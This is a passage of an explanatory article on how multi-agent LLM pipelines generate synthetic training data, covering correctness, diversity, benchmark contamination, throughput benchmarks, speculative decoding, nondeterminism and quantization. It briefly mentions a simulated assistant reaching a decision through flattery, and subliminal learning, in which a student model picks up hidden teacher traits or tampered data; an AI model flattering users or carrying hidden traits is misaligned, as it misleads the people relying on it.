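# Quality, Diversity and Contamination in Large Datasets Generated by LLM Agents

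## What an agent data pipeline is and how its output can go wrong

Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote, wholly or in part. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text. Developers now add text written by other models, in some cases trillions of tokens.

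Much of the newer data comes from pipelines in which several LLMs take separate roles. One invents a task, another attempts it, others simulate the customer or the software, and one more grades the result. An LLM in such a role, often equipped with tools, is called an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more generally as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. The model whose output becomes training data is called the generator, or teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

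Cost is one reason to generate such data. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026), a paper from PayPal, reports that a human annotator produces 10 to 40 tool-using conversations an hour and that most of them fail review, so 10,000 usable ones take months. Real customer logs would be cheaper, but they contain payment credentials and personal details. Annotating tool use is also harder than ordinary labeling, because the annotator has to understand each software interface, supply arguments of the right type and check the results (*FABRIC*; Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). Another reason is that some material, such as long step-by-step reasoning, is rare in natural text.

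### One row, from seed to dataset

A pipeline processes rows. Each row starts from a seed and either becomes one training example or is dropped along the way. In an invented example, the seed is a kitchen appliance shop's returns policy, which allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and a sentence describing an impatient customer.

A task writer, the first LLM, turns the seed into a scenario in which Maria wants a refund for a €40 kettle that arrived 34 days ago. The scenario also records the right outcome, which is no refund and an offer of repair under warranty. The row can go wrong even at this stage, because the task writer may set a goal that the shop's records do not support. Khedar and colleagues give the example of a customer who disputes a charge that does not appear in the simulated records. The resulting conversation looks normal but teaches the student to make things up. Their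 pipeline therefore screens scenarios before any conversation starts, first with programmed checks and then with a model that answers six questions about each one. Scenarios can also be too similar, which can't be seen from any single row. Running one prompt ten thousand times may produce ten thousand scenarios about late kettle returns.

A second LLM plays Maria, the customer. It may be far more patient than she would be, or volunteer an order number that a real customer would have to look for. Khedar and colleagues try to prevent this by giving each simulated customer 23 traits, such as age bracket and emoji use. They also use a setting in which the customer never quite says what she wants, so the assistant has to ask.

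The assistant is the agent whose behavior the student will copy. It looks up the order, reads the delivery date and decides. It can miscount the days or invent a warranty clause. It can also reach the right decision in a way nobody would want the student to copy, such as by using flattery. The trajectory is the full record of the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

The tools are not connected to a real shop, so a tool simulator, also an LLM, writes the order system's replies. If it wrongly reports that the kettle arrived 14 days ago, the assistant will grant a refund that is consistent with everything it saw but incorrect. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a pipeline in which LLMs simulate every tool. People checked 200 simulated replies, many of them to deliberately faulty calls, and found 94% correct. In a larger run graded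 by an LLM, 58% of the bad replies rejected a valid call, 32% had the right status but the wrong content, and 10% accepted a call that should have failed. Many errors arose when a tool's description did not cover the case and the simulator made up the missing details.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If 94% of simulated replies are correct and errors fall at random, a task with eight tool calls would avoid simulator errors only 61% of the time (0.94 to the eighth power). Errors were concentrated in certain tools in *SynthTools*, where 57% of the tools made no error in eight to ten test calls and about a tenth made two or more, so dropping the worst tools removes a good part of the errors. Khedar and colleagues instead keep a separate record of the shop's state, and every simulated reply must agree with it. Across 49,331 conversations, their assistants averaged 9.66 out of 10 for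 not inventing tool calls or results. They report no run without the record, so its contribution is unknown, and the component that updates it is itself an LLM.

Next, a judge, an LLM that scores or accepts examples, reads the trajectory, and a filter discards whatever falls below a threshold. The judge may pass a courteous conversation that ends in the wrong refund. It may also fail one in which the assistant correctly refuses a refund, because Maria did not get what she wanted. If the filter discards many correct refusals, the remaining data will show assistants that always grant refunds. Giving the judge the expected outcome, as Khedar and colleagues do, guards against this as long as the scenario is sound.

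The results suggest two further problems with filtering on success. Scores for invented facts correlated only weakly with success (about 0.21), so the filter would do little to catch invented facts. Success rates also ranged from 51% to 67% across customer profiles, so keeping only successes would underrepresent difficult customers, though the paper does not test this. The judge has not yet been calibrated against human ratings.

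The yield is the share of started rows that pass every filter. It matters for speed as much as for quality. A pipeline that starts 1,000 rows an hour and keeps 40% delivers 400 examples an hour, while one that starts 600 and keeps 80% delivers 480.

### Four properties of a dataset

Verma and colleagues list five requirements for agent data: consistent arguments and call order, replayable traces, a machine-readable format, diversity, and generation without human labor. These cover correctness and diversity, but they don't require the data to be free of test content or traits passed on from the teacher model, either of which can spoil a dataset without making any example look bad.

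An example is correct when its answer is true, its code works, or its tool call does what the situation requires. A dataset is diverse when its examples cover different tasks and approaches, including rare cases, rather than just different names and amounts. It is free from test content when it contains none of the questions that developers will later use to evaluate the student, either word for word or as semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. It is free from unwanted traits when training on it gives the student no unintended tendencies, whether from the teacher or from someone who tampered with the data.

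Errors, repetition and test contamination can each occur without the others. Ten thousand conversations in which an agent correctly refuses a late refund for a kettle are accurate, but nearly worthless after the first few dozen. If the conversations cover a thousand products and a hundred kinds of complaint but the tool simulator gets the dates wrong, the data are diverse but false. A correctness filter won't remove test content, because a reworded benchmark question with the right answer passes it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, turns Kaggle data-science competitions into training tasks and scores its models on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions. Such a pipeline must be designed to keep the training and test competitions separate.

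A teacher's traits are harder to see in the data. If the teacher habitually steers customers toward one courier and the habit shows in the conversations, a careful reader can find it. Researchers also study subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, so reading the examples would not reveal it.

Automatic checks can accept a wrong example as correct, because they compare it with a reference that a model also wrote. In one task from Castellani and colleagues, a customer returns two items with defective screens and requests an exchange. The reference solution instead pays a refund of $649.48, which is the right amount for the two items, and adds both to the warehouse's stock on hand. An assistant that made exactly these calls would count as correct, even though the customer didn't ask for a refund and defective items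 shouldn't go back into stock.

### From single prompts to agent pipelines

The earliest widely used method needed one model and a few prompts. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a language model wrote new instructions with inputs and outputs, and was then trained on the examples that passed a filter. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that the process began with 175 handwritten instructions. It also describes how Alpaca reused the method with answers from a stronger OpenAI model, which made the teacher and student separate models.

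*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, replaced the handwritten starting set with raw documents and divided the work among many agents. One group of agents rewrites a document to suit the target skill. Another writes tasks from the result, following a list of task types (43 for reading comprehension alone). A pair of agents then proposes ways to make each task harder and carries them out. In one example, the agents rewrote an article on uric acid as a passage arguing that high levels raise the risk of heart disease. They then wrote a multiple-choice question about which finding would strengthen the argument, and revised it to include a more tempting wrong answer.

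The method produced about 22 million instructions for 17 skills from seeds that included no benchmark questions. A model trained on these and 3.8 million older examples scored 83% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained on only the older examples scored 74%. The first model had nearly seven times as much training data, so its higher score could be due to the use of agents, the larger volume of data, or both.

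By 2025, pipelines were simulating whole working environments. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, collected more than 3,000 real tools for its Kimi K2 model and used LLMs to generate over 20,000 more. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes thousands of generated agents with different tool sets, tasks with explicit grading criteria, simulated users, and a tool simulator that keeps a record of earlier actions and is designed to fail sometimes. A judge keeps only the trajectories that meet the criteria. The pipeline runs real code in isolated test environments for programming tasks, because simulated results would be least convincing there.

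Outsiders can examine little of this data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) observes that several leading developers of open models use synthetic data as the core of reinforcement learning for agents, but release neither the datasets nor detailed recipes. What the public knows about scale therefore comes from the projects that do publish, and they count different things. Castellani and colleagues started from 100 fields such as finance and healthcare, divided them into 6,800 environments, and generated 85,447 tools, of which 73,883 passed their checks. From these they built 79,925 tasks. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 161,608 simulated tool-use examples, about 1.3 billion tokens. *TOUCAN* (2025) offers 1.5 million examples that use real tools. *K2-Horizon* is larger by orders of magnitude, with reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, 259 million programming tasks,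 and about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in all for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

At such sizes, checking becomes the main use of compute. Castellani and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens to generate the tools and tool sequences of one environment and about 943,000 to audit them. Each finished task took a further 260,000. The *K2-Horizon* team, by contrast, left most of its synthetic pre-training data unverified. It removed broken output, such as truncated text and endless loops, but did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict filtering would discard these and reduce diversity, which it calls the main constraint on its design. This argument is plausible for worked mathematics in pre-training, but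 it is weaker for Maria's kettle, where one mistaken tool call is most of what the student would learn.

### What kinds of study can answer

Evidence about these pipelines comes from several kinds of research, and a result from one seldom settles a question that belongs to another.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| System benchmark | Time a pipeline on fixed hardware | How many tokens or finished examples does it produce per hour? |
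| Report from a running system | Describe what happened in actual use | Which rows fail, stall or finish first? |
| Generation experiment | Send similar prompts many times and compare the outputs | How soon does a model repeat itself? |
| Pipeline ablation | Remove or replace one component | What does an extra agent, model or persona change? |
| Filtering study | Compare a filter's verdicts with known answers | How much bad data passes, and how much good data goes? |
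| Training experiment | Train students on different datasets | Does a difference in the data change the student? |
| Corpus audit | Search a finished dataset for benchmark items | How much test content does it hold? |
| Teacher-student experiment | Give a teacher a known trait and test the student for it | Which traits pass through the data? |

A generation experiment can show that a model repeats itself without showing that the repetition harms a student model trained on its output. Training a student on the data can show this harm, but may not identify which rows caused it.

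The largest gap in the research is between work on speed and work on quality. Systems papers usually report throughput, the number of tokens or finished examples produced per unit of time on fixed hardware, while papers on data quality tend to leave out timing. Castellani and colleagues report token counts without generation times. Khedar and colleagues write that generation takes days where annotation took months, but give no rate. Matrix, Meta's framework for running many data-generating agents at once, mainly addresses speed, while FinePhrase, a project on rewritten web text, comes closer to covering both. To assess most claims that faster generation makes worse data, a reader has to combine a timing from one paper with a quality measurement from another, usually made with different models on different tasks.

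## Throughput benchmarks and what they measured about quality

Research on speed is usually separate from research on quality, but Meta's *Matrix* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both to some extent. They timed three data pipelines against existing programs on the same hardware, and also scored the output for two of them. They report 2 to 15 times the throughput "without compromising output quality", and their tables are detailed enough for a rough check of both claims.

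### How Matrix moves a row from agent to agent

In many pipelines a central program, the orchestrator, controls which agent acts next. For Maria's kettle, it would get the customer's message from one LLM, pass it to the assistant, send the assistant's request to the order system, and so on, waiting for each response before continuing. One orchestrator can manage hundreds of such conversations at once, but with many thousands it falls behind, and the GPUs (the processors that run the models) sit idle.

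Matrix gives each row its own orchestrator, which travels with the row as a message. The message holds the conversation history, any intermediate results, and the rules for choosing the next agent. When the assistant receives the message, it reads the history, adds its reply, and forwards the message to a randomly chosen copy of the next agent. The last agent, called the sink, writes the finished trajectory to disk.

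The agents store nothing between messages (they are stateless), so any copy of the assistant can continue any conversation, and operators can add copies of one role without changing the others. The agents do little computing themselves and instead send prompts to a shared pool of model servers and tool calls to containers, isolated environments that each hold the state of one task. Long pieces of conversation stay in shared storage and messages carry only references to them, which cut peak network traffic by about 20% in one test.

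Matrix also caps the number of rows in progress so that the model servers don't receive more requests than they can handle. Once the cap is reached, a new row starts only when another finishes. In the largest dialogue test, the cap was 50 rows per GPU, or 12,400 rows on 248 GPUs.

Message passing takes little time. When Wang and colleagues timed 200,000 dialogues, queues between agents accounted for less than 0.1% of a typical row's elapsed time. With dummy agents that returned prepared text instead of calling a model, Matrix completed about 1,100 dialogues a second, far more than the models could supply.

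### How one slow row holds up a batch

Matrix schedules rows individually, while many data-processing systems schedule them in batches. Suppose a pipeline has four slots. Most kettle conversations take one minute, but one in which Maria keeps arguing takes ten. A batch-level scheduler loads four rows and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next four. If the long conversation is in the first batch, three slots sit empty for nine minutes, and the pipeline finishes four rows in ten minutes. A row-level scheduler refills each slot as soon as it is free, so it finishes the long conversation and 30 short ones in the same time.

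Larger batches are more likely to contain a slow row, which delays the whole batch. If one conversation in 40 takes ten minutes and the rest take one, a batch of four takes 1.9 minutes on average and a batch of 50 takes 7.5. A row-level scheduler with 50 slots would finish 50 rows every 1.2 minutes on average. The difference is smaller in practice, because many batches share the same GPUs and one can use capacity that another leaves idle.

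Real outputs vary even more in length than these invented ones. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning at Moonshot AI, reports single outputs ranging from a few hundred to 96,000 tokens.

### The three comparisons

The table gives the older program's figure first and Matrix's second. The tokens per finished example are calculated from the published totals.

| | Collaborative Reasoner | Questions from web pages | Tau2-bench |
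|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 248 A100 GPUs | 256 A100 GPUs | 104 H100 GPUs |
| Main model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | gpt-oss-120b |
| Cap on rows in progress | 5,000 / 12,400 | 14,000 / 14,000 | 500 / 1,500 |
| Running time (hours:minutes) | 9:03 / 4:17 | 12:57 / 17:58 | 1:14 / 1:15 |
| Finished examples | 300,000 / 1,000,000 | 410,755 / 1,192,799 | 1,519 / 22,800 |
| Tokens per second | 18,917 / 129,833 | 2,778 / 5,853 | 2,654 / 41,003 |
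| Reported speed-up | 6.8 times | 2.1 times | 15.4 times |
| Tokens per finished example | 2,056 / 2,002 | 316 / 317 | 7,295 / 8,131 |
| Average quality score | 0.4732 / 0.4778 | none | 0.5918 / 0.5921 |

In Collaborative Reasoner, one model plays both a teacher and a student who discuss a question, here from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, until they agree or run out of turns. The quality score, agreement correctness, measures how often they agree on the right answer. The older program, which has a single orchestrator, stopped getting faster at around 5,000 simultaneous dialogues, so Wang and colleagues ran it at that setting. Matrix's throughput kept growing almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

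The dialogues were about the same length in both systems, which suggests that Matrix saved waiting time rather than just generating less text per dialogue. If both systems always ran as many dialogues at once as they could, the average dialogue took about nine minutes in the older program and a little over three in Matrix.

The second pipeline searches web pages for questions that require reasoning. Of 25 million pages, a language check removed 3.68%, and a small Llama model trained to recognize reasoning content rejected 90.24%. This model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Only the remaining 6% went to a 70-billion-parameter model, which rejected 0.44% of the original pages for low quality scores. Another 0.19% had no final answer in the required format, and 5.45% passed. The small model therefore made nearly all the rejections, and about nine in ten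 of the pages that reached the large model passed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many good pages the small model rejected.

Such a severe filter also affects speed. In a trial on 500,000 pages, Matrix was allowed to process 14,000 rows at once but reached only about 700, because the program reading the pages couldn't replace them as fast as the filter discarded them. Splitting the input into 20 parts made the pipeline 61% faster.

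The older, batch-level program in this comparison was built on Ray Data, a general-purpose data-processing tool that Wang and colleagues do not present as optimized for agents. It ran 240 batches of 50 rows at a time, whereas Matrix used 20 streams of 700. Wang and colleagues used the smaller batches because batches of 700 would have made the load on the GPUs rise and fall sharply. In the trial, Matrix itself was about 11% slower when it divided the work 240 ways. If that difference carries over to the full run, row-level scheduling alone accounts for a speed-up closer to 1.9 times than 2.1 times.

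The Ray Data program produced 4.4 questions per 100 pages and Matrix produced 4.8, or 8% more. With millions of pages, chance can't explain this difference. The Ray Data program processed only 9.3 million pages, which may have differed from the rest, or it may have left some questions unfinished when the run stopped. The published totals are too imprecise to identify the cause, because they contain an unexplained gap larger than the difference between the two systems. A pass rate of 5.45% on 25 million pages would give about 1,362,500 questions, but the table reports 1,192,799, which is 4.77%.

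In Tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a simulated customer and an assistant use software tools to solve telephone-service problems. A program then replays every tool call from the start and checks the resulting database to calculate a reward. The older program ran all the tools on one machine and stopped getting faster at about 500 conversations. Matrix spread them over 1,500 containers on many machines, so the 15.4-fold gain in throughput mostly measures the limits of a single machine.

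That factor is also approximate. Dividing the older program's token total by its running time gives 2,506 tokens per second instead of the published 2,654, which would raise the speed-up to 16.4. The speed-up is 14.7 when counted in finished conversations, because conversations in Matrix were 11% longer on average. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference in length. The two runs may have covered different mixes of tasks, or the older program may have lost more of its long conversations.

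### Was quality really unchanged?

The two average scores hardly differed between the two systems. This is unsurprising, because both systems used the same models in the same roles, and a program that only carries messages between agents should not affect what the models write. The scores are mainly useful for detecting faults, such as losing parts of a conversation or sending a reply to the wrong one.

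The Collaborative Reasoner result is a strong test of that kind. If the dialogues are treated as independent, chance would typically cause a difference of about 0.001 with this many of them. The actual difference was 0.0046 in Matrix's favor, which is small but larger than chance would suggest. The Tau2-bench result is a weaker test because the older program finished only 1,519 conversations, so that program's average is uncertain by about 0.025 either way. A drop of two percentage points in Matrix could have gone unnoticed.

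Matrix kept quality unchanged, but its score of 0.4778 means that about 522,000 of its million dialogues did not end in agreement on the right answer. Higher throughput at the same quality also produces these dialogues faster, and a pipeline would have to filter them out before training.

Wang and colleagues report no quality score for the web questions. The pipeline has an optional check that compares the answer found on a page with one the model works out independently, but the published filtering figures include no rejections for disagreement between the two.

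The benchmarks did not measure diversity in any of the three cases. A million dialogues can have the same average score as 300,000 and still be more repetitive, especially if both sets start from the same questions, because each question would then appear more than three times as often. The benchmarks also didn't include searching the output for test content or training a student on it. The claim about quality is well supported for average correctness in one pipeline and reasonably supported in a second, but these benchmarks don't show whether a student would learn as much from each example.

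### Faster servers with the same probabilities

Matrix changes how rows move between agents. Developers can also speed up the servers that run the models, and some of these methods can change what the models write. To produce each token, an LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one. If a speed-up doesn't change those probabilities, the data should have the same errors and variety as before, on average.

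Continuous batching and prefix caching should both meet this condition, because with exact arithmetic neither would change any probability. Continuous batching applies row-level scheduling to single tokens. The server calculates the next token for many conversations at the same time, and when one conversation ends, another immediately takes its place. With prefix caching, if ten thousand prompts begin with the same returns policy, the server processes the policy once and stores the intermediate results for the other prompts.

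In speculative decoding, a smaller draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. This looks riskier for quality because a second model writes part of the text, but the server keeps only the tokens before the first rejection.

The acceptance rule protects the output. Let *p(x)* be the large model's probability for token *x*, and *q(x)* the draft model's. The server accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, *p(x)/q(x)*). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p(x) − q(x)*), so it chooses only among tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the large model would.

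For example, suppose the next word is either "refund" or "repair". The draft model gives "refund" a probability of 0.7, and the large model gives it 0.4. The server accepts a proposed "refund" with probability 4/7, so the word appears with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. With probability 0.3, the draft model proposes "refund" but the server rejects it and outputs "repair" instead. The draft model also proposes "repair" with probability 0.3, and the server always accepts it, so "repair" appears with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Both words appear with exactly the large model's probabilities.

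The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. Token *x* is drafted and accepted with probability min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*), and the replacement step adds the probability needed to reach *p(x)*. A poor draft model slows generation by causing more rejections, but it doesn't make the output worse.

*Phrase-Level Speculative Decoding on a Frozen Target* (Naidu, 2026) uses a simpler rule, for servers that always choose the most probable token. The server accepts drafted text only while it matches the large model's own first choice. A small added component made a 4-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as fast on school mathematics problems, with the same output apart from rounding effects. Some systems use looser rules that accept any plausible token, and these don't guarantee the same output.

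Speculative decoding typically cuts waiting time by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and works best when GPUs are not fully loaded, according to vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used model server. Large data pipelines are designed to keep GPUs fully loaded, but the method can still be useful there. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a form of it on 100 H100 GPUs to generate the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, a dataset of rewritten web text, at about 9,200 tokens per second per GPU.

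This kind of speed may be indirectly linked to diversity. Instead of using a draft model, a server can copy likely continuations from earlier text. Qin and colleagues simulated this for groups of answers to the same prompt. The server produced 1.70 tokens per checking step when it could copy only from the current answer, and 2.53 when it could also copy from 15 others, because answers to the same prompt share many phrases. Repetitive output is therefore faster to generate this way. If developers chose prompts by tokens per second on such a server, they could end up favoring the ones that produce the least varied data. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

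### How batch size can change an answer

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most unrepeatable LLM output to this effect. GPU programs add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process together. That number depends on how busy the server is, so a row's output can depend on unrelated traffic. Prefix caching can also change the order, because the server may divide the calculation differently when part of the text is already stored.

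The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the server always took the most probable token and should have produced the same text every time, but it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

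These differences can affect correctness as well as wording. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models used BF16, a common 16-bit number format coarse enough to round 1.00012 to 1. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. More than 90% of the model's answers to another set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across the combinations, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

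Reasoning models are especially sensitive to differences in setup because they write long answers and often have two nearly equal choices for the next token. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too.

Random sampling largely hides the effect. When Yuan and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 answers to each AIME problem, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across setups, and BF16 was not consistently worse than 32-bit numbers. A pipeline that samples at random would probably produce different rows on a busier server, but their average quality would be about the same. Rounding also seems to add little diversity, because the 80 Feynman texts shared their first 102 tokens.

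Developers therefore can't reproduce a particular row exactly, even with the same prompt and settings. This makes it harder to find out why a row went wrong, or whether a change to the pipeline caused a difference in its output. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of these programs took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such programs.

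In some models, the output depends on the batch for reasons beyond rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an expert may have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on which other conversations the server is processing. No study appears to have generated the same dataset at different batch sizes and compared the diversity of the results or the student models trained on them.

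### Quantized and smaller generators

Quantization does change the probabilities. It stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. In the simplest version, the server divides each number by a fixed step and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the largest number in a group is 1.27, an 8-bit format has steps of 0.01 and stores 0.434 as 0.43, while a 4-bit format has steps of about 0.18 and stores it as 0.36. The rounding affects every layer. *AIS* (2026) points out that the quantized model therefore gives different scores to possible next tokens, even though it started from the same parameters.

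The 8-bit version of a model is not always faster than the 16-bit version. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 2,135 tokens per second for an 8-bit version on one GPU with 16 simultaneous requests, against 1,165 for the 16-bit version. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), also with 16 simultaneous requests, the 8-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long per record as the 16-bit version, for unknown reasons.

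Results on quality differ too. For the Indic model, average accuracy on 32 benchmarks changed by only 0.0006 after 8-bit quantization, with 17 scores rising and 15 falling. The average excludes an instruction-following test, where the 8-bit version returned empty responses 11.7% of the time and the 16-bit version 10.3%. Empty responses would lower the yield of a data pipeline.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 commercial services that offer gpt-oss-120b, the model used in Matrix's Tau2-bench test. The six services sold as 8-bit or "turbo" scored 5.5 points lower than the full-precision services on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on another. Commercial services can differ in other ways, so the comparison of two versions of the Indic model is better evidence of the effect of 8-bit numbers alone. *Token Arena* is more useful for estimating what a developer who rents a fast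 service might get.

Similar average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) compares quantized models by how far their probabilities have moved from the original's. This distance predicted how many answers would change, but it did not reliably predict whether they would get better or worse. A developer who checks only average accuracy could therefore approve a quantized generator that makes mistakes on different problems from the original.

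For training data, the important question is whether a student learns less from a quantized teacher. No published study seems to have tested this directly by generating one dataset with a full-precision teacher and another with a quantized version of it, then training identical students on each.

The closest evidence comes from a related method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, reports that a 4-bit teacher ran fast but lowered the result to "tier-4" quality on the guide's own scale. The harm could be smaller when a student is trained on finished text, because it learns only from the tokens the teacher chose and not directly from every small error in the teacher's probabilities.

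Reinforcement learning offers another partial comparison, since the model trains on text written by a quantized copy of itself. *Jet-RL* (2026) found that combining 8-bit generation with 16-bit training could make accuracy collapse on long outputs and difficult tasks. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the model being updated, which the training method assumes wrote the text, and the slightly different model that did. *FP8-RL* (2026) corrects for the mismatch by reweighting the samples. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), which also uses 8-bit numbers for training, adjusts the limits on each update and reports 16-bit quality at up to 1.5 times the training throughput. Ordinary training on a saved dataset doesn't assume that the model being trained wrote the text, so these failures don't show that quantized generators write worse examples.

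Replacing the generator with a smaller model changes the output probabilities more obviously, but it can save much more GPU time. Niklaus and colleagues generated about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They compare this with about 1.1 million for REWIRE, an earlier rewriting project that used a 70-billion-parameter model. Speculative decoding and other differences between the projects also contributed to the 30-fold difference in speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. For most of their prompts, they found little benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters.

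## Reports from running systems: which samples are lost or arrive first

Engineering for speed can change a dataset even if it doesn't change what any model writes. A pipeline that runs thousands of rows at once gets short trajectories back before long ones, and the long ones have more time to crash or reach a limit. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that difficult tasks often need longer answers, so both effects favor easy examples. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because an agent stuck in a loop also produces a long trajectory, and a program that fails immediately produces a short one.

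Early arrival matters when training starts before generation ends. Failures matter for any dataset, including one that nobody trains on until it is complete.

### Short runs finish first

Reports of some samples arriving before others come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns to repeat what scored well. In synchronous training, every update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch. Asynchronous training updates the model once enough attempts have finished, while the others continue.

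Suppose a system has 1,000 slots and refills each one as soon as it is free. Four in five runs take one minute and the rest take ten. In the first nine minutes, about 3,460 short runs finish and no long ones do. A model that trains on batches of 500 would complete six updates before training on a long run. After that, the mix of finished runs gradually approaches four short runs to one long run, because every long run also finishes, ten minutes after it starts.

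The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that short outputs tend to dominate the first training batches. To counter this bias, the system can limit how many runs from each dataset are in progress at once, so that a dataset of quick tasks doesn't crowd out the others. It can also discard short runs that come back early, until the mix of lengths settles. The report doesn't give the size of the bias with or without these measures.

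Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different approach. Before the first update, Upstage's system generates several times as many runs as one batch needs, which gives long runs time to finish. It then sorts the finished runs by length, divides them into bins and draws from every bin, so each batch contains both short and long runs. Upstage is concerned that a model trained on whichever runs finished first might learn a false connection between length and reward.

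Long runs are also at a disadvantage in this kind of training because the model changes while they are in progress, so by the end their first part comes from an outdated version. Dropping every run that contains outdated text would mostly remove long ones. Upstage's system keeps a run if enough of its text is recent, and excludes only the old part from training. It still discards runs with too little recent text, and the report doesn't give their number or length.

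*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, provides evidence that asynchronous training need not favor quick tasks. The model learns machine-learning engineering, where testing one program can take minutes or hours. Over 40 matched steps, asynchronous generation cut the average time per step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. The team recognized that tasks that finish or fail quickly could appear more often, but in two asynchronous runs, the number of steps in which each task appeared stayed within two of the median.

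This result fits the example with 1,000 slots, in which the bias fades as long as every run eventually finishes. It also depends on the design choice to send all 16 attempts at a task to training together, so a quick attempt can't arrive before a slow one at the same task. The counts show that tasks were balanced over the whole of training, but they don't rule out a bias in the first few updates.

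### What carries over to a finished dataset

If a pipeline finishes every row before training begins, the order in which rows arrive doesn't affect the dataset's contents. Developers can then shuffle the rows, and they don't need Upstage's bins or DeepSeek's rule for discarding early runs. Outdated text isn't a problem either, because the generator normally stays the same throughout.

The bias can return if the developer stops at a target number of rows, though with continuous refilling the effect is small in a large dataset. In the example above, stopping at 100,000 finished rows leaves 1,000 unfinished, about 710 of them long, so long runs would make up 19.5% of the data instead of 20%. If the developer instead starts 2,000 rows together and keeps the first 1,000 to finish, all 1,000 would be short.

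Some reinforcement learning systems start more runs than they need. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, warn that stopping such a batch early biases the collected data toward short responses. Their system therefore loads no new prompts until it has finished the ones it already holds. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, request 512 runs and stop when 256 are complete, but they save the unfinished runs and continue them in the next step. An offline pipeline that stopped early without saving the unfinished runs would permanently lose the long ones.

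Those losses would affect some tasks more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that the length of answers to mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 4,000 to 4,500 tokens within a batch. Among answers to the same problem, it was typically below 1,500 with one training method and 2,400 with another. Length therefore depends largely on the problem, so a pipeline that loses long runs will tend to lose particular problems altogether, which reduces diversity as well as average difficulty.

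### Why long runs fail more often

If a run has the same small chance of failing in every minute, whatever it is doing, longer runs are less likely to finish because they have more minutes in which to fail. At a failure rate of *λ* per hour, a run that takes *t* hours has a probability exp(−*λt*) of finishing.

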